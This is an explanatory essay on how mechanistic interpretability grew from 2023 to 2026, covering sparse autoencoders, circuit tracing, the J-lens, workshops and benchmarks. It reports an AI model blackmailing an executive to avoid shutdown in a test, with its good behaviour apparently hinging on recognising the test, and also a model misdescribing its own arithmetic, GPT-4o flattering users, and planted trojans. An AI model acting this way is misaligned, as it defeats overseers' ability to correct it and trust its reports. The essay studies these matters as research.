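Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in this model. That figure includes every feature in the largest autoencoder, but only about 12 million of them responded to anything in the sample. Some of the others might have responded to rarer text.

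The features were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the group had trained the autoencoders only on text. Some concerned deception, biological weapons or faults in computer code. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these features, because a model can represent the idea of lying without lying.

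Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set its activity very high, the model kept bringing up the bridge, and Anthropic let the public talk to this version for 24 hours. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. The company said it wanted people to see the impact that interpretability could have.

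The demonstration made a technical result easy to grasp and was decent evidence that the feature influences the model's behaviour. But the Sonnet work gave newcomers little to build on. The model was proprietary and Anthropic did not publish its size, so outsiders could look at the features but not run the same experiments.

### Gemma Scope

OpenAI's TopK autoencoders had a similar limitation. Lieberum and colleagues noted that much of the research on modern models, including research by OpenAI and Anthropic, used proprietary models and usually examined only one layer.

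Outsiders could not easily do the same on an open model either. Storing the activations from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about 9 billion weights, takes about 100 terabytes for 8 billion tokens of text. Gemma Scope covers three places in each layer, and the activations for this model and a smaller one took up about 17,000 terabytes. The project used more than a fifth as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3.

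In August 2024, Google DeepMind released a set of autoencoders under a licence that let anyone use them if they gave credit. The main release contained more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. It covered every layer of two models and a few layers of a third, and came with a tutorial, an online demonstration and a list of open problems.

Gemma Scope let newcomers download trained sparse autoencoders instead of taking on the large engineering project of training their own. A student could start by asking what a feature does, or whether it helps with a real task. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes the successor, Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in 2025 for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion weights.

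The gift also influenced what newcomers studied by making sparse autoencoders one of the easiest topics to work on. Researchers soon found serious weaknesses in them.

### Tracing the steps of an answer

An autoencoder shows which features are present, but not how one leads to another. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a method for connecting features into circuits. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one answer and how they influenced each other.

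In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the findings. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then arrived at Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model combined two facts instead of recalling a memorised answer.

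The researchers also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer while another works out that the last digit is 5. When asked how it did the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. This explanation did not match its calculation, which is one reason to study a model's internals. The researchers expected to show that the model did not plan ahead when writing rhyming verse, but they found that features for possible rhymes were active before it began the second line.

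Anthropic said that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that understanding one graph took a few hours of human work. It also warned that some of the mechanisms it found might be artifacts of the tools.

Two months later the company released code for making such graphs on small open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the code to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, who were in the Anthropic Fellows programme, with mentoring from two of the company's researchers. Decode Research, the toolmaker that a MATS scholar had co-founded, put the graphs on its website Neuronpedia. The graphs for Google's Gemma model relied on networks from Gemma Scope, which Google had made freely available.

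This gave newcomers a lot to do. They could type in a prompt, look at the resulting graph, and change a feature to test their explanation. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) also listed a notebook and an interface for programmers. Anthropic published graphs that nobody there had analysed and invited others to explain them, much as Nanda had invited people to work on his list of problems.

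### Amodei's call for more people

Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, was the most prominent appeal for recruits. Amodei described a race between understanding AI models and making them more powerful. He compared the goal to a medical scan that could find a model's tendency to lie, seek power or yield to jailbreaks. He thought companies might have the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable not to understand how such systems worked.

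He encouraged researchers in companies, universities and nonprofits to join, and said that interpretability suited academics because much of it resembled basic science and did not need huge computing resources. He singled out neuroscientists, who could collect data from artificial networks much more easily than from brains. He also told rival companies that Anthropic would seek a commercial advantage from interpretability, and that they should invest too if they wanted to prevent this.

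The essay contains two dates that are easy to confuse:

- Amodei would bet strongly that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, which means between 2030 and 2035.
- Anthropic's own goal was that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

The goal is at least three years ahead of his forecast, although somewhat less demanding. Someone who began a five-year doctorate in 2025 would finish in 2030, after the period that worried him most. On his own view, then, the people most worth recruiting were those who could contribute almost immediately, such as trained scientists and engineers.

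His best evidence of practical progress was an experiment in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several teams succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but it does not show how they would have done without the tools.

### Reading words the model has not written

Anthropic's best-known result since the essay concerns the steps a model computes but does not write down. In July 2026 the company published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, does not need a sparse autoencoder. For each word in the model's vocabulary, researchers measure how a tiny change in a layer's activations would alter the model's chance of saying that word later. They average this over many texts to get one direction per word, and can then read off the words whose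 directions best match a new activation.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The paper's lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the spider pattern for the ant pattern changed the answer from 8 to 6. In another test, swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to match.

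Removing these word patterns left the model fluent but reduced its success at multi-step reasoning to almost nothing. The group compared the patterns to the global workspace, an idea from a neuroscience theory that a small amount of information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once. They did not claim that the model has experiences.

For safety, the most useful example is a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model never did so in the ordinary test. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test, which an evaluator watching only the behaviour could easily have missed. (Suppressing the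 patterns might also have disturbed the model in other ways.)

Anthropic released code and a demonstration on open models, and invited outside comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Nanda reports that he reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He found that ten short texts were enough for the lens to work well, so a newcomer can try it with far less computation than training a suite of autoencoders requires.

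Nanda expected the lens to help auditors come up with possible explanations when they examine a model, but not to flag everything important reliably, and he thought it would raise many false alarms. He added that basically no existing interpretability technique was reliable enough to meet that standard. He was not discussing Amodei's goal for 2027, but his remark suggests that interpretability was still far from that goal fifteen months after the essay.

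### Attention from other scientists

The laboratories' results reached neuroscientists and students quickly. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) explained the Claude 3 Sonnet features a week after the paper came out. In July 2026 Ruiqi Liang, of the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab, posted slides on the workspace paper three days after publication. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, joked that Anthropic had already claimed several times to read its model's thoughts, but noted that working neuroscientists had taken an interest.

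Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the global workspace theory, discussed the work with Anthropic over several rounds before publication and suggested experiments. For example, they asked whether the model's patterns switch on abruptly, because in people information enters consciousness suddenly once a signal is strong enough. Anthropic added an analysis in which ambiguous evidence stayed ambiguous in the early layers and resolved to one reading in the later ones.

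This is a real contribution to interpretability by two eminent neuroscientists, but neither switched fields. The people who commented on Olah's circuits essay in 2020 did something similar on a smaller scale. A lab blog post or a set of slides is even weaker evidence that someone has moved into interpretability, because people can explain a paper without working on the subject.

### Who joined the teams

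Anthropic's 2025 announcement and Amodei's essay both advertised posts for research scientists and research engineers, but neither gave the size of the team. Author lists are a rough substitute. The count for 2026 comes from Liang (2026), in *【DL輪読会】Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the reading-group slides mentioned above.

| Anthropic paper | Authors | Names not on the earlier papers in this table |
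|---|---|---|
| "Towards Monosemanticity", October 2023 | 24 | not applicable |
| "Scaling Monosemanticity", May 2024 | 26 | 14 |
| "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", March 2025 | 27 | 9 |
| Global workspace paper, July 2026 | 16 | 9 |

Interpretability papers from the leading companies had become much larger projects than the six-author *Zoom In*. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope had ten authors. But author lists don't show how many people a team employed, because they can include colleagues from other teams and leave out anyone working on something else. A new name might also belong to someone who had been at Anthropic for years.

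A few of the new names do show people moving into the company:

- Hoagy Cunningham co-wrote the outside paper on sparse autoencoders in 2023, and was an author at Anthropic by May 2024.
- Monte MacDiarmid, who had received a grant from Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, was also on the May 2024 paper.
- Callum McDougall, who co-wrote the report on the 2023 ARENA course, was on the papers of 2024 and 2025.
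- Mateusz Piotrowski went from the fellowship in 2025 to the global workspace paper in 2026.

These matches are by name, but mistakes are unlikely because the names are unusual and the field is small. All four had worked on interpretability or alignment before they appeared on the company's main papers. So had Michael Hanna, Piotrowski's partner on the tracing tools, who had published a study of a circuit in 2023. The laboratories seem to have hired people whom courses, grants and independent projects had already brought into the field. This hiring matters more for keeping people in the field than for attracting them, because newcomers are more likely to stay if the work can lead to a salaried job.

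Salaried work also appeared outside the three large companies. Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups and that a few companies already specialized in the subject. Entrants in Apart's 2024 hackathon had used software from one of them, Goodfire. These companies give people who like the technical work another place to do it. Amodei expected commercial demand to come largely from industries that have to explain their decisions, such as mortgage lending. A researcher who moves into that work may still be doing mechanistic interpretability, but would no longer necessarily be working on catastrophic risk.

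## Interpretability enters universities and conferences, 2023 to 2026

Until mid-2023, mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly shared their results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops, and rarely published in academic venues. By July 2026, a workshop on the subject at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had 801 submissions.

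Universities could do a lot for recruitment, because a professor can work on a subject for decades and train students in it. But the newcomers entered a field where others had studied the internals of language models for years, mostly for reasons that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

### The field that already existed

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) began publishing detailed studies of language models' internals around 2016. Wiegreffe (2024) dates their first workshop, BlackboxNLP, to November 2018 and the first interpretability track at a major NLP conference to July 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the workshop immediately became one of the most popular at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

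These researchers had already argued about many of the questions that newcomers would debate later. By 2019, for example, they were debating whether a model's prediction can be explained by which words an attention head attends to. They had also learned to distrust linear probes, and some early probes had seemed to extract more information from random lists of numbers than from a trained model's activations.

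The trouble is that a probe is itself a small learner, so it can learn a task instead of reading the answer from the model. One remedy, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, is a control task. Researchers give every word an arbitrary label, train the same kind of probe to predict those labels, and compare the two scores. With invented numbers:

| Probe | Score on parts of speech | Score on arbitrary labels | Difference |
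|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 97% | 95% | 2 points |
| Simple | 92% | 60% | 32 points |

The complex probe has the better score, but it can memorise almost anything, so its 97% is weak evidence about the model. The simple probe gives much better evidence. This matters to anyone who hopes to monitor deployed AI systems with probes.

### How the newcomers missed it

Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this to a historical accident. When Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, machine learning research was mostly about images. At that year's ICML, over three times as many papers cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Circuit analysis was new to computer vision, but when Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, it was continuing work that NLP researchers had begun five years earlier.

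Beginners had little chance of finding out about earlier work because popular guides started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that newcomers may have taken academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest, though many academics didn't know the forum discussions existed.

In 2023, academics complained that some new interpretability work overlooked or repeated earlier research. Yonatan Belinkov wrote that one paper on reading and controlling models' representations had ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas said it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

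The complaints had some basis. Nanda's guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. NLP researchers had also worked on sparse encodings since at least 2018. But the newcomers also produced new results. Olsson and colleagues excited the older community by explaining how two attention heads in different layers work together, whereas earlier studies had described heads one at a time.

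### Four meanings, four memberships

Saphra and Wiegreffe split the technical and cultural senses of "mechanistic" into four meanings, and the choice among them decides who belongs to the field. Their account gives these answers for four kinds of work:

| Work | Finds causes inside the model | Describes the model's internals | Comes from the newcomers' community | Any interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
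| Study of induction heads, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probe for parts of speech, 2017 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The 2022 paper that Nanda credited with activation patching | Yes | Yes | Not according to Nanda | Yes |
| Highlighting the pixels behind an image label | No | No | Not at first | Yes |

Only the last meaning covers everyone, and it was common by 2024, when many of the older researchers had adopted the label. Andreas remarked that mechanistic interpretability seemed to differ from other interpretability mainly in "the authors' social network".

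The two groups remained separate despite sharing a name. The newcomers preferred general machine-learning conferences and their own workshops to specialist NLP venues, partly because of ACL's former rules on preprints (papers posted publicly before review). Belinkov publicly invited them to submit to the NLP venues anyway, arguing that shared conferences would help the community grow.

### From forum posts to journals

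In 2023 the newcomers' research began to appear at academic conferences. ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, accepted Wang and colleagues' study of indirect objects that year and the outside paper on sparse autoencoders by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues in 2024. ICML 2024 hosted the first of the field's large workshops. Its organisers included Nanda; Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist; Mor Geva, who had published in the older field; and Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the 2023 post on when interpretability research is too risky to publish.

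Reviews and reference works came next. Bereska and Gavves noted in 2024 that the most accessible introductions were scattered across blogs and lists. Their review, one of three from about that time, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). In January 2025 more than 20 researchers released *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a separate work from the public spreadsheet of Nanda's problems with the same title. They came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several safety nonprofits and universities including Harvard and MIT, and one gave MATS as his affiliation. The paper appeared in TMLR that September, less than three years after Nanda's problems appeared as forum posts.

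University researchers are more prominent in the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues. Eighteen of its 27 authors gave university affiliations, including Oxford, Edinburgh, Tel Aviv and the Technion. The group also released code notebooks that reproduce well-known findings, so students can learn by running them, much as ARENA's participants did. Naomi Saphra, who had described the divide between the two communities in 2024, was one of the authors.

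Some academics brought methods from outside computer science to mechanistic interpretability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that philosophers should be continuing partners in the field, helping to clarify its concepts and refine its methods, and use three open problems to show what philosophy could add. Most of the group worked at the University of Copenhagen, in its Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence or in computer science. A philosopher could write such a paper as one project among many.

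### How fast the numbers grew

The best count of papers covers the older field of interpretability and analysis in NLP. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) found in *From Insights to Actions* that ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences, published 90 such papers in 2020 and 160 in 2023. This 78% growth was the fastest of any track that existed throughout the period. The definition is broad, and it includes a 2023 EMNLP track that also covered language modelling in general, which may have raised that year's figure.

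The count leaves out the machine-learning conferences, the alignment forums and Anthropic's online papers, where most of the newcomers' work appeared. So most of the 78% probably came from people who already worked in NLP, and academic interpretability was growing without the alignment community's help.

For the newcomers' side, the nearest thing to a count is the workshop series.

| Workshop | Submissions | Growth since the previous one |
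|---|---|---|
| ICML, July 2024 | 143 | not applicable |
| NeurIPS, December 2025 | 320 | 124% |
| ICML, July 2026 | 801 | 150% |

Over the two years, submissions to the workshop doubled about every ten months. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, put attendance in 2025 at over 600. In 2026 ICML gave the workshop room for only about 200 posters in the hall, so the organisers accepted further papers of sufficient quality as virtual posters.

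Much of machine learning was growing too. Neu and Paquette (2026) report in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that workshop proposals rose from about 150 to 247 in a year. They accepted 44, including the one on mechanistic interpretability. At least 60 of the proposals had some form of "agentic AI" in the title, so interpretability was far from the most popular subject.

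Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, say that the major AI conferences were all growing roughly exponentially. The three, who were the workshop's programme chairs, calculated that two more doublings would bring it to about 3,200 submissions, roughly the size of ICLR in 2022. At the recent rate, that would take about 20 months.

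Submitting to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop is also easier than submitting to a main conference. In their call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), the organisers welcomed work at any stage, including papers that ICML had already accepted or that NeurIPS was still reviewing, so some of the 801 papers were written for another conference.

### More papers than people

Arditi and colleagues investigated the growth because many of the 2026 submissions seemed to them to be "AI slop". Despite their expertise in the subject, they often read an abstract three times without understanding its claims.

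Two changes in authorship show that the number of papers grew faster than the number of people. (The counts below come from multiplying their percentages by the totals.)

| | ICML 2024 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a single author | about 13 (9%) | about 190 (24%) |
| Papers whose first author led more than one submission | about 9 (6%) | about 150 (19%) |

One person was first author on six papers in 2026, but solo authors explain only part of the growth. Papers with two or more authors rose from about 130 to about 610.

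Single-author papers also increased at TMLR, by a factor of 13 in one year, according to a comment on the analysis from someone who helps to run the journal. The journal responded with a quota that limits anyone who writes only solo papers to two submissions a year.

Arditi and colleagues estimated how much of each paper an AI system had written by splitting the text into chunks, running them through the commercial detector Pangram, and calculating the share that scored above 0.75. Pangram's chief executive gave them free use of the software. The detector recognises a style of writing, so it can't show whether AI also designed the experiments, and it may flag the prose of a careful scientist who used a chatbot to improve their English.

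Papers by solo authors and by people who led several submissions looked more AI-written than average. Over 90% of the papers that the organisers chose as spotlights had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged as AI-written. This suggests that papers written heavily with AI tended to contain weaker research, although reviewers who dislike the style may also have marked them down.

The chairs rejected 59 papers before review for incomprehensible abstracts or badly fabricated references, after a person had checked every paper that the automatic screens flagged. In 2026, half of the reviews had at least one chunk flagged as AI-written, and 17% were flagged throughout. For 24 heavily AI-written papers that had both a human review and an AI-written one, the AI-written review's score was 1.38 points higher on average. As AI systems write more of the reviews, acceptance at a workshop becomes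 weaker evidence that a newcomer has done good work.

Interpretability may be especially open to automation by AI agents. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) called the subject "a dream problem for research agents", because the experiments run entirely on a computer and an agent can test the findings by intervening on the model. A beginner in 2022 found the subject easy to enter for much the same reasons. Tan thought that by 2025 the hard part had become checking and trusting the results, rather than getting agents to run experiments. He demonstrated a system that checks whether a study followed its plan, whether its experiments can be repeated, and whether its findings hold more generally.

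Some of the people who wrote solo papers in 2026 may have taught themselves the subject without a laboratory or mentor, as the free tools and problem lists were meant to allow. Others may have wanted a paper to list on their CVs. Nobody has reported which of them had entered AI safety, or which would have done so without interpretability.

### Did the concern about catastrophe come too?

Nobody seems to have surveyed academics in interpretability about whether the subject had changed their views on catastrophic risk. The closest is a survey that Mosbach and colleagues ran between March and June 2024. They asked 138 people in NLP, 41% of them doctoral students, about their work and their opinion of interpretability.

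Of the 138 respondents, 54 worked on the science of language models, the category that included interpretability, and 21 listed safety as a research area. Respondents could choose several areas, so anywhere from none to 21 of the 54 (39%) may have worked on both. Even 39% could overstate the share concerned about catastrophe, because in NLP "safety" often means preventing offensive or harmful answers.

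Nearly everyone, 133 of the 138, thought interpretability was important. They gave these reasons most often:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Understanding models' limitations and capabilities | 90% |
| Explaining models to users | 66% |
| Making models more trustworthy | 59% |
| Making models more capable | 50% |

Half the respondents therefore valued the research partly for the effect that some safety researchers had feared when they argued against publishing it. Several people objected to judging it by usefulness at all, and one wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." Most respondents did not work on interpretability, and the survey came before the workshop's growth, so it is better evidence about the university world the newcomers were joining than about the newcomers.

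In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford hoped to recruit "even more of my smartest colleagues", and one of his four suggestions was to "diversify away from AI safety". He had no example of a safety success to offer them. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. Nobody has publicly identified a circuit or activation responsible for the flattery.

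Potts still connected interpretability to safety. He wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging how risky a model was, he would rely on huge amounts of adversarial testing in the near term but also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term. But his advice is awkward for anyone who sees the subject as a way into alignment research, because a pitch may appeal to more academics by leaving out the reason for recruiting them.

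David Bau, whose laboratory had received alignment grants from Open Philanthropy, made a related case at the NeurIPS workshop in December 2025. The organisers had asked him to respond to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post in which Nanda and others asked researchers to aim at a meaningful step towards advanced AI going well and to check their progress on a measurable task. They accepted projects driven by curiosity if these eventually passed such a check. In his talk, published as *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), he answered with the history of Venetian glassmaking, whose transformation in the seventeenth century reminded him of interpretability's situation. His defence of curiosity does not show how much he worries about catastrophe, since Olah defends curiosity and worries about catastrophe too.

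The workshop gave equal standing to safety and scientific understanding as motives. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno justified the 2026 meeting by saying that not knowing how networks work causes problems for both. They also built the programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious research. A student could attend for the science and still hear the argument about safety, as MATS scholars did in their reading groups, but nobody at the workshop would assess whether it had persuaded them.

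Questions about safety have reached academic papers. Barez and colleagues wrote their survey to examine whether understanding models makes them safer, and found that this common assumption among interpretability researchers was largely untested. They also defended curiosity as a separate reason to study networks. Saphra and other researchers from the older field helped write a paper that covers deception and models that behave well only when they detect a test. But working on a safety question is weaker evidence of recruitment than changing one's career or mind. Yoshua Bengio, the most prominent signatory, had led the International AI Safety Report before the survey appeared, so his concern cannot have come from taking part in the survey.

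Academics can contribute to alignment research without worrying about catastrophe. For example, researchers studying grammar developed control tasks, which would also improve a probe meant to detect a deceptive model. Motive matters more when researchers choose their next problem or when the field loses support. Saphra and Wiegreffe expected that the alignment community might one day abandon mechanistic interpretability, and that the field would then lose some of its funding and many of its researchers. Others would continue because they believe people should understand the tools they use. The academics most likely to stay would then be those who never saw interpretability as alignment research.

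## Benchmarks in robustness and open exploration in interpretability compared

Robustness research has had a leaderboard since 2020, but interpretability had no shared benchmarks for most of its history. Critics have argued since 2023 that it needs them, and researchers began building them on a larger scale in 2025.

### Two places to start

| | Adversarial robustness | Mechanistic interpretability |
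|---|---|---|
| First project | Attack a published defence, or train a model to resist a standard attack | Repeat a known result, such as the indirect-object circuit, then look for something new |
| Time to a first result | Probably days for an attack, longer for a defence | A weekend to a few weeks |
| How others judge it | Accuracy under an agreed attack | Whether the evidence convinces them |
| Career credit | Conference papers and leaderboard places | At first forum posts, prizes and mentoring places, later also workshop and conference papers |
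| Safety argument met on the way | Attackers can fool systems in use | A capable model might deceive its overseers |

The difference in how others judge work in the two fields is well documented. RobustBench publishes its rules, while Barez and colleagues wrote in 2026 that interpretability still lacked widely accepted standards for benchmarks and evaluation. Hackathon reports and Nanda's advice to work in sprints of one or two weeks support the times given for interpretability.

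The times for robustness are an impression based on how much computation the work requires. In adversarial training with a seven-step attack, each update needs seven extra gradient calculations, so training takes about eight times as long as usual. Someone who attacks another group's finished network doesn't have to do this training.

The row on career credit is also based on an impression, since nobody seems to have compared the careers of people who started in the two fields. The safety arguments appear in both fields' papers and courses, but what a particular student heard depended on the supervisor. A robustness student whose professor had an Open Philanthropy grant may have heard more about catastrophe than an interpretability student in a linguistics group.

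### What a shared score gives and costs

A shared score lets strangers compare their work. If a model gets half of RobustBench's 10,000 CIFAR-10 images right, the standard error from the choice of images is about √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005, or half a percentage point, so a three-point lead is very unlikely to be luck.

A score also makes refutation quick. A student who finds a stronger attack can disprove a famous laboratory's robustness claim without anyone's permission, and the result leaves little room for dispute because anyone can see that the altered picture still shows, for example, a cat.

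The drawback of benchmarks is that people work on whatever the score measures. Robustness researchers got better at making models resist tiny pixel changes, though Gilmer and colleagues could find no real attacker who was limited to them. The rules fixed what the attacker could do, so a beginner could climb the leaderboard without asking whether the threat was realistic.

### What exploration gives and costs

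Exploration suits subjects where nobody yet knows what to measure. Olah and Jermyn point out in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics. Experiments can help researchers choose between known theories, but they can't help much if nobody has proposed the right one.

They give an example from their own work. A change to how they trained sparse autoencoders looked promising on summary statistics, and they didn't realize the statistics were misleading until they looked at individual features.

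Open exploration leaves room for people from other sciences. A neuroscientist can use tuning curves to study a network without first beating a benchmark score. Exploration also allows for surprises, as when Anthropic's researchers expected to find that a model did not plan ahead when writing rhyming verse, but found evidence that it did.

However, the researcher also chooses which examples to show. Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT working on interpretability and adversaries (Filan, 2023), complained that a 2017 article by Olah and others showed easily recognisable synthetic pictures of what neurons respond to, while typical pictures from deep layers were much murkier. When another group tested whether such pictures helped people predict a neuron's response, ordinary photographs helped more. A commenter replied that a synthetic picture can show which part of a photograph matters to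 the neuron. Casper accepted this, but still thought rigorous tests would have served the field better.

Olah and Jermyn partly answer the charge of cherry-picking. They argue that Robert Hooke's drawing of cells would have been a discovery even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first, because neither chance nor a flaw in the lens could produce so much structure. They think the weights between curve detectors are equally convincing. This is a good argument that the structure is real, but it doesn't show that the proposed explanation is right or that the rest of the network is as orderly. Olah and Jermyn also warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" in this kind of research.

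### Casper's case for a common scale

In February 2023 Casper began a twelve-post series with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*. He argued that AI safety is at its core an engineering problem, so tools meant to help with it should by now be helping engineers. He found that none of the four papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021 with "interpretability" in their titles tested its method on anything of practical value. This is a small sample, and none of the papers was about circuits.

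Casper thought the circuits work relied on chosen examples, simple tasks and a great deal of expert labour, and had not produced tools that could compete with other methods. He praised the studies of curve detectors and modular addition as thorough enough to leave little doubt. But he pointed out that people use neural networks for problems they can't solve with a simple program, so success on tasks with simple solutions may not carry over to those problems.

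*EIS II* illustrates the argument with a parable based on a real failure in 2015, when Google's image software labelled some Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice, a skilled interpretability researcher, works out which neurons are responsible and publishes several kinds of evidence. When another researcher edits the model as her explanation suggests, it begins to label gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains very few images of Black people. He adds more and retrains the model, which mostly fixes the fault.

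Casper concluded that interpretability should not have its own grading curve. If retraining, or simply testing the model on more inputs, does the job better, engineers should use that. He named three jobs on which any method could compete:

- predicting how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs
- changing its behaviour by editing it
- replacing it with something simpler that does the same work

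He and several colleagues had built a benchmark for the first job. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden fault that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch. Nine interpretability methods then generated pictures meant to reveal the triggers, and people tried to pick the right trigger from a list. With any single method, they succeeded less than half the time on average, and they did best with the pictures from all nine together. The test is relevant to deception because a trigger need not appear in any test data, just as a deceptive model might misbehave only on a cue that its developers never tried.

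The parable proves little, since Casper chose how it ended. According to a commenter, Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop the software from labelling anything a gorilla, which doesn't support Alice but isn't Bob's solution either.

Another commenter compared interpretability to early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their promise. People were right to judge electric cars gently, but they could still measure them by the same standards as petrol cars. Comparing the range and price of the two throughout showed when electric cars were catching up.

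A third reply was that understanding small mechanisms often proves useful in ways nobody can predict, and that theories from toy problems have helped with real ones many times in science. Casper agreed that this has happened in science, but said the toy work should lead to competitive engineering at some point, and he saw no clear trend towards this after six years of research on circuits.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said he would not worry much about the lack of useful tools if researchers had a clear plan that explained why the tools would come late, because others could check whether the plan was on track. He was more worried about people working from a rough intuition. Nanda replied that researchers had to deal with superposition before they could properly study circuits in language models, which gave Anthropic a reason to concentrate on it.

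Casper's opening post mentioned Redwood's REMIX programme as one of several pushes to bring many more people into interpretability. Greenblatt said he would not necessarily argue for more people and found it plausible that the field already had too many. He cared more about the quality and direction of the work. Another reader asked what newcomers should do instead of trying one of Nanda's 200 problems. Ngo asked the same question in response to Segerie's critique half a year later.

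A more recent forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to the common scale itself. Interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of looking inside a model and then compete with methods that skip it. The post argues that research will survive only if it beats other methods, whether or not it explains anything. Casper would probably have accepted that if the goal was a safer model. The objection matters more to someone who expects today's simpler methods to fail on later models.

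### A benchmark for sparse autoencoders

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) scored more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures. Until then, researchers had mostly compared autoencoders by how well they rebuilt a model's activations with a given number of active features. The new measures include whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict when it activates, and whether researchers can remove a model's knowledge of one subject without damaging the rest.

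One measure tests for feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder can represent a pig with one active feature instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig". Anyone who relied on the second feature to find mammals would miss the pigs.

The main result was that Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, came first on five of the eight measures at the usual numbers of active features, though they were slightly worse than the best designs at reconstructing activations. The older scoring method would not have shown this advantage. Karvonen and colleagues also reported that simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders on several tasks, which is the comparison Casper wanted.

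The measures turned out to be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six tests from SAEBench, a benchmark he had helped to build and called the de facto standard. He ran each test five times on the same autoencoder and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be meaningful.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
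|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept from five features (113 datasets) | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Removing a misleading association, by switching off ten features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Damaging one classifier and sparing related ones, by switching off 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In the last row, an autoencoder would have to score almost twice the average before anyone could be confident from one run that it was better.

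Chanin then used artificial data built from 16,384 known features, so he could tell which autoencoders had found the right ones. He included a perfect autoencoder that he had given the correct answers. On the test of misleading associations, 11 of 35 ordinary autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one. On the test in the last row, autoencoders often scored lower the longer they trained. He recommended that researchers stop using both tests.

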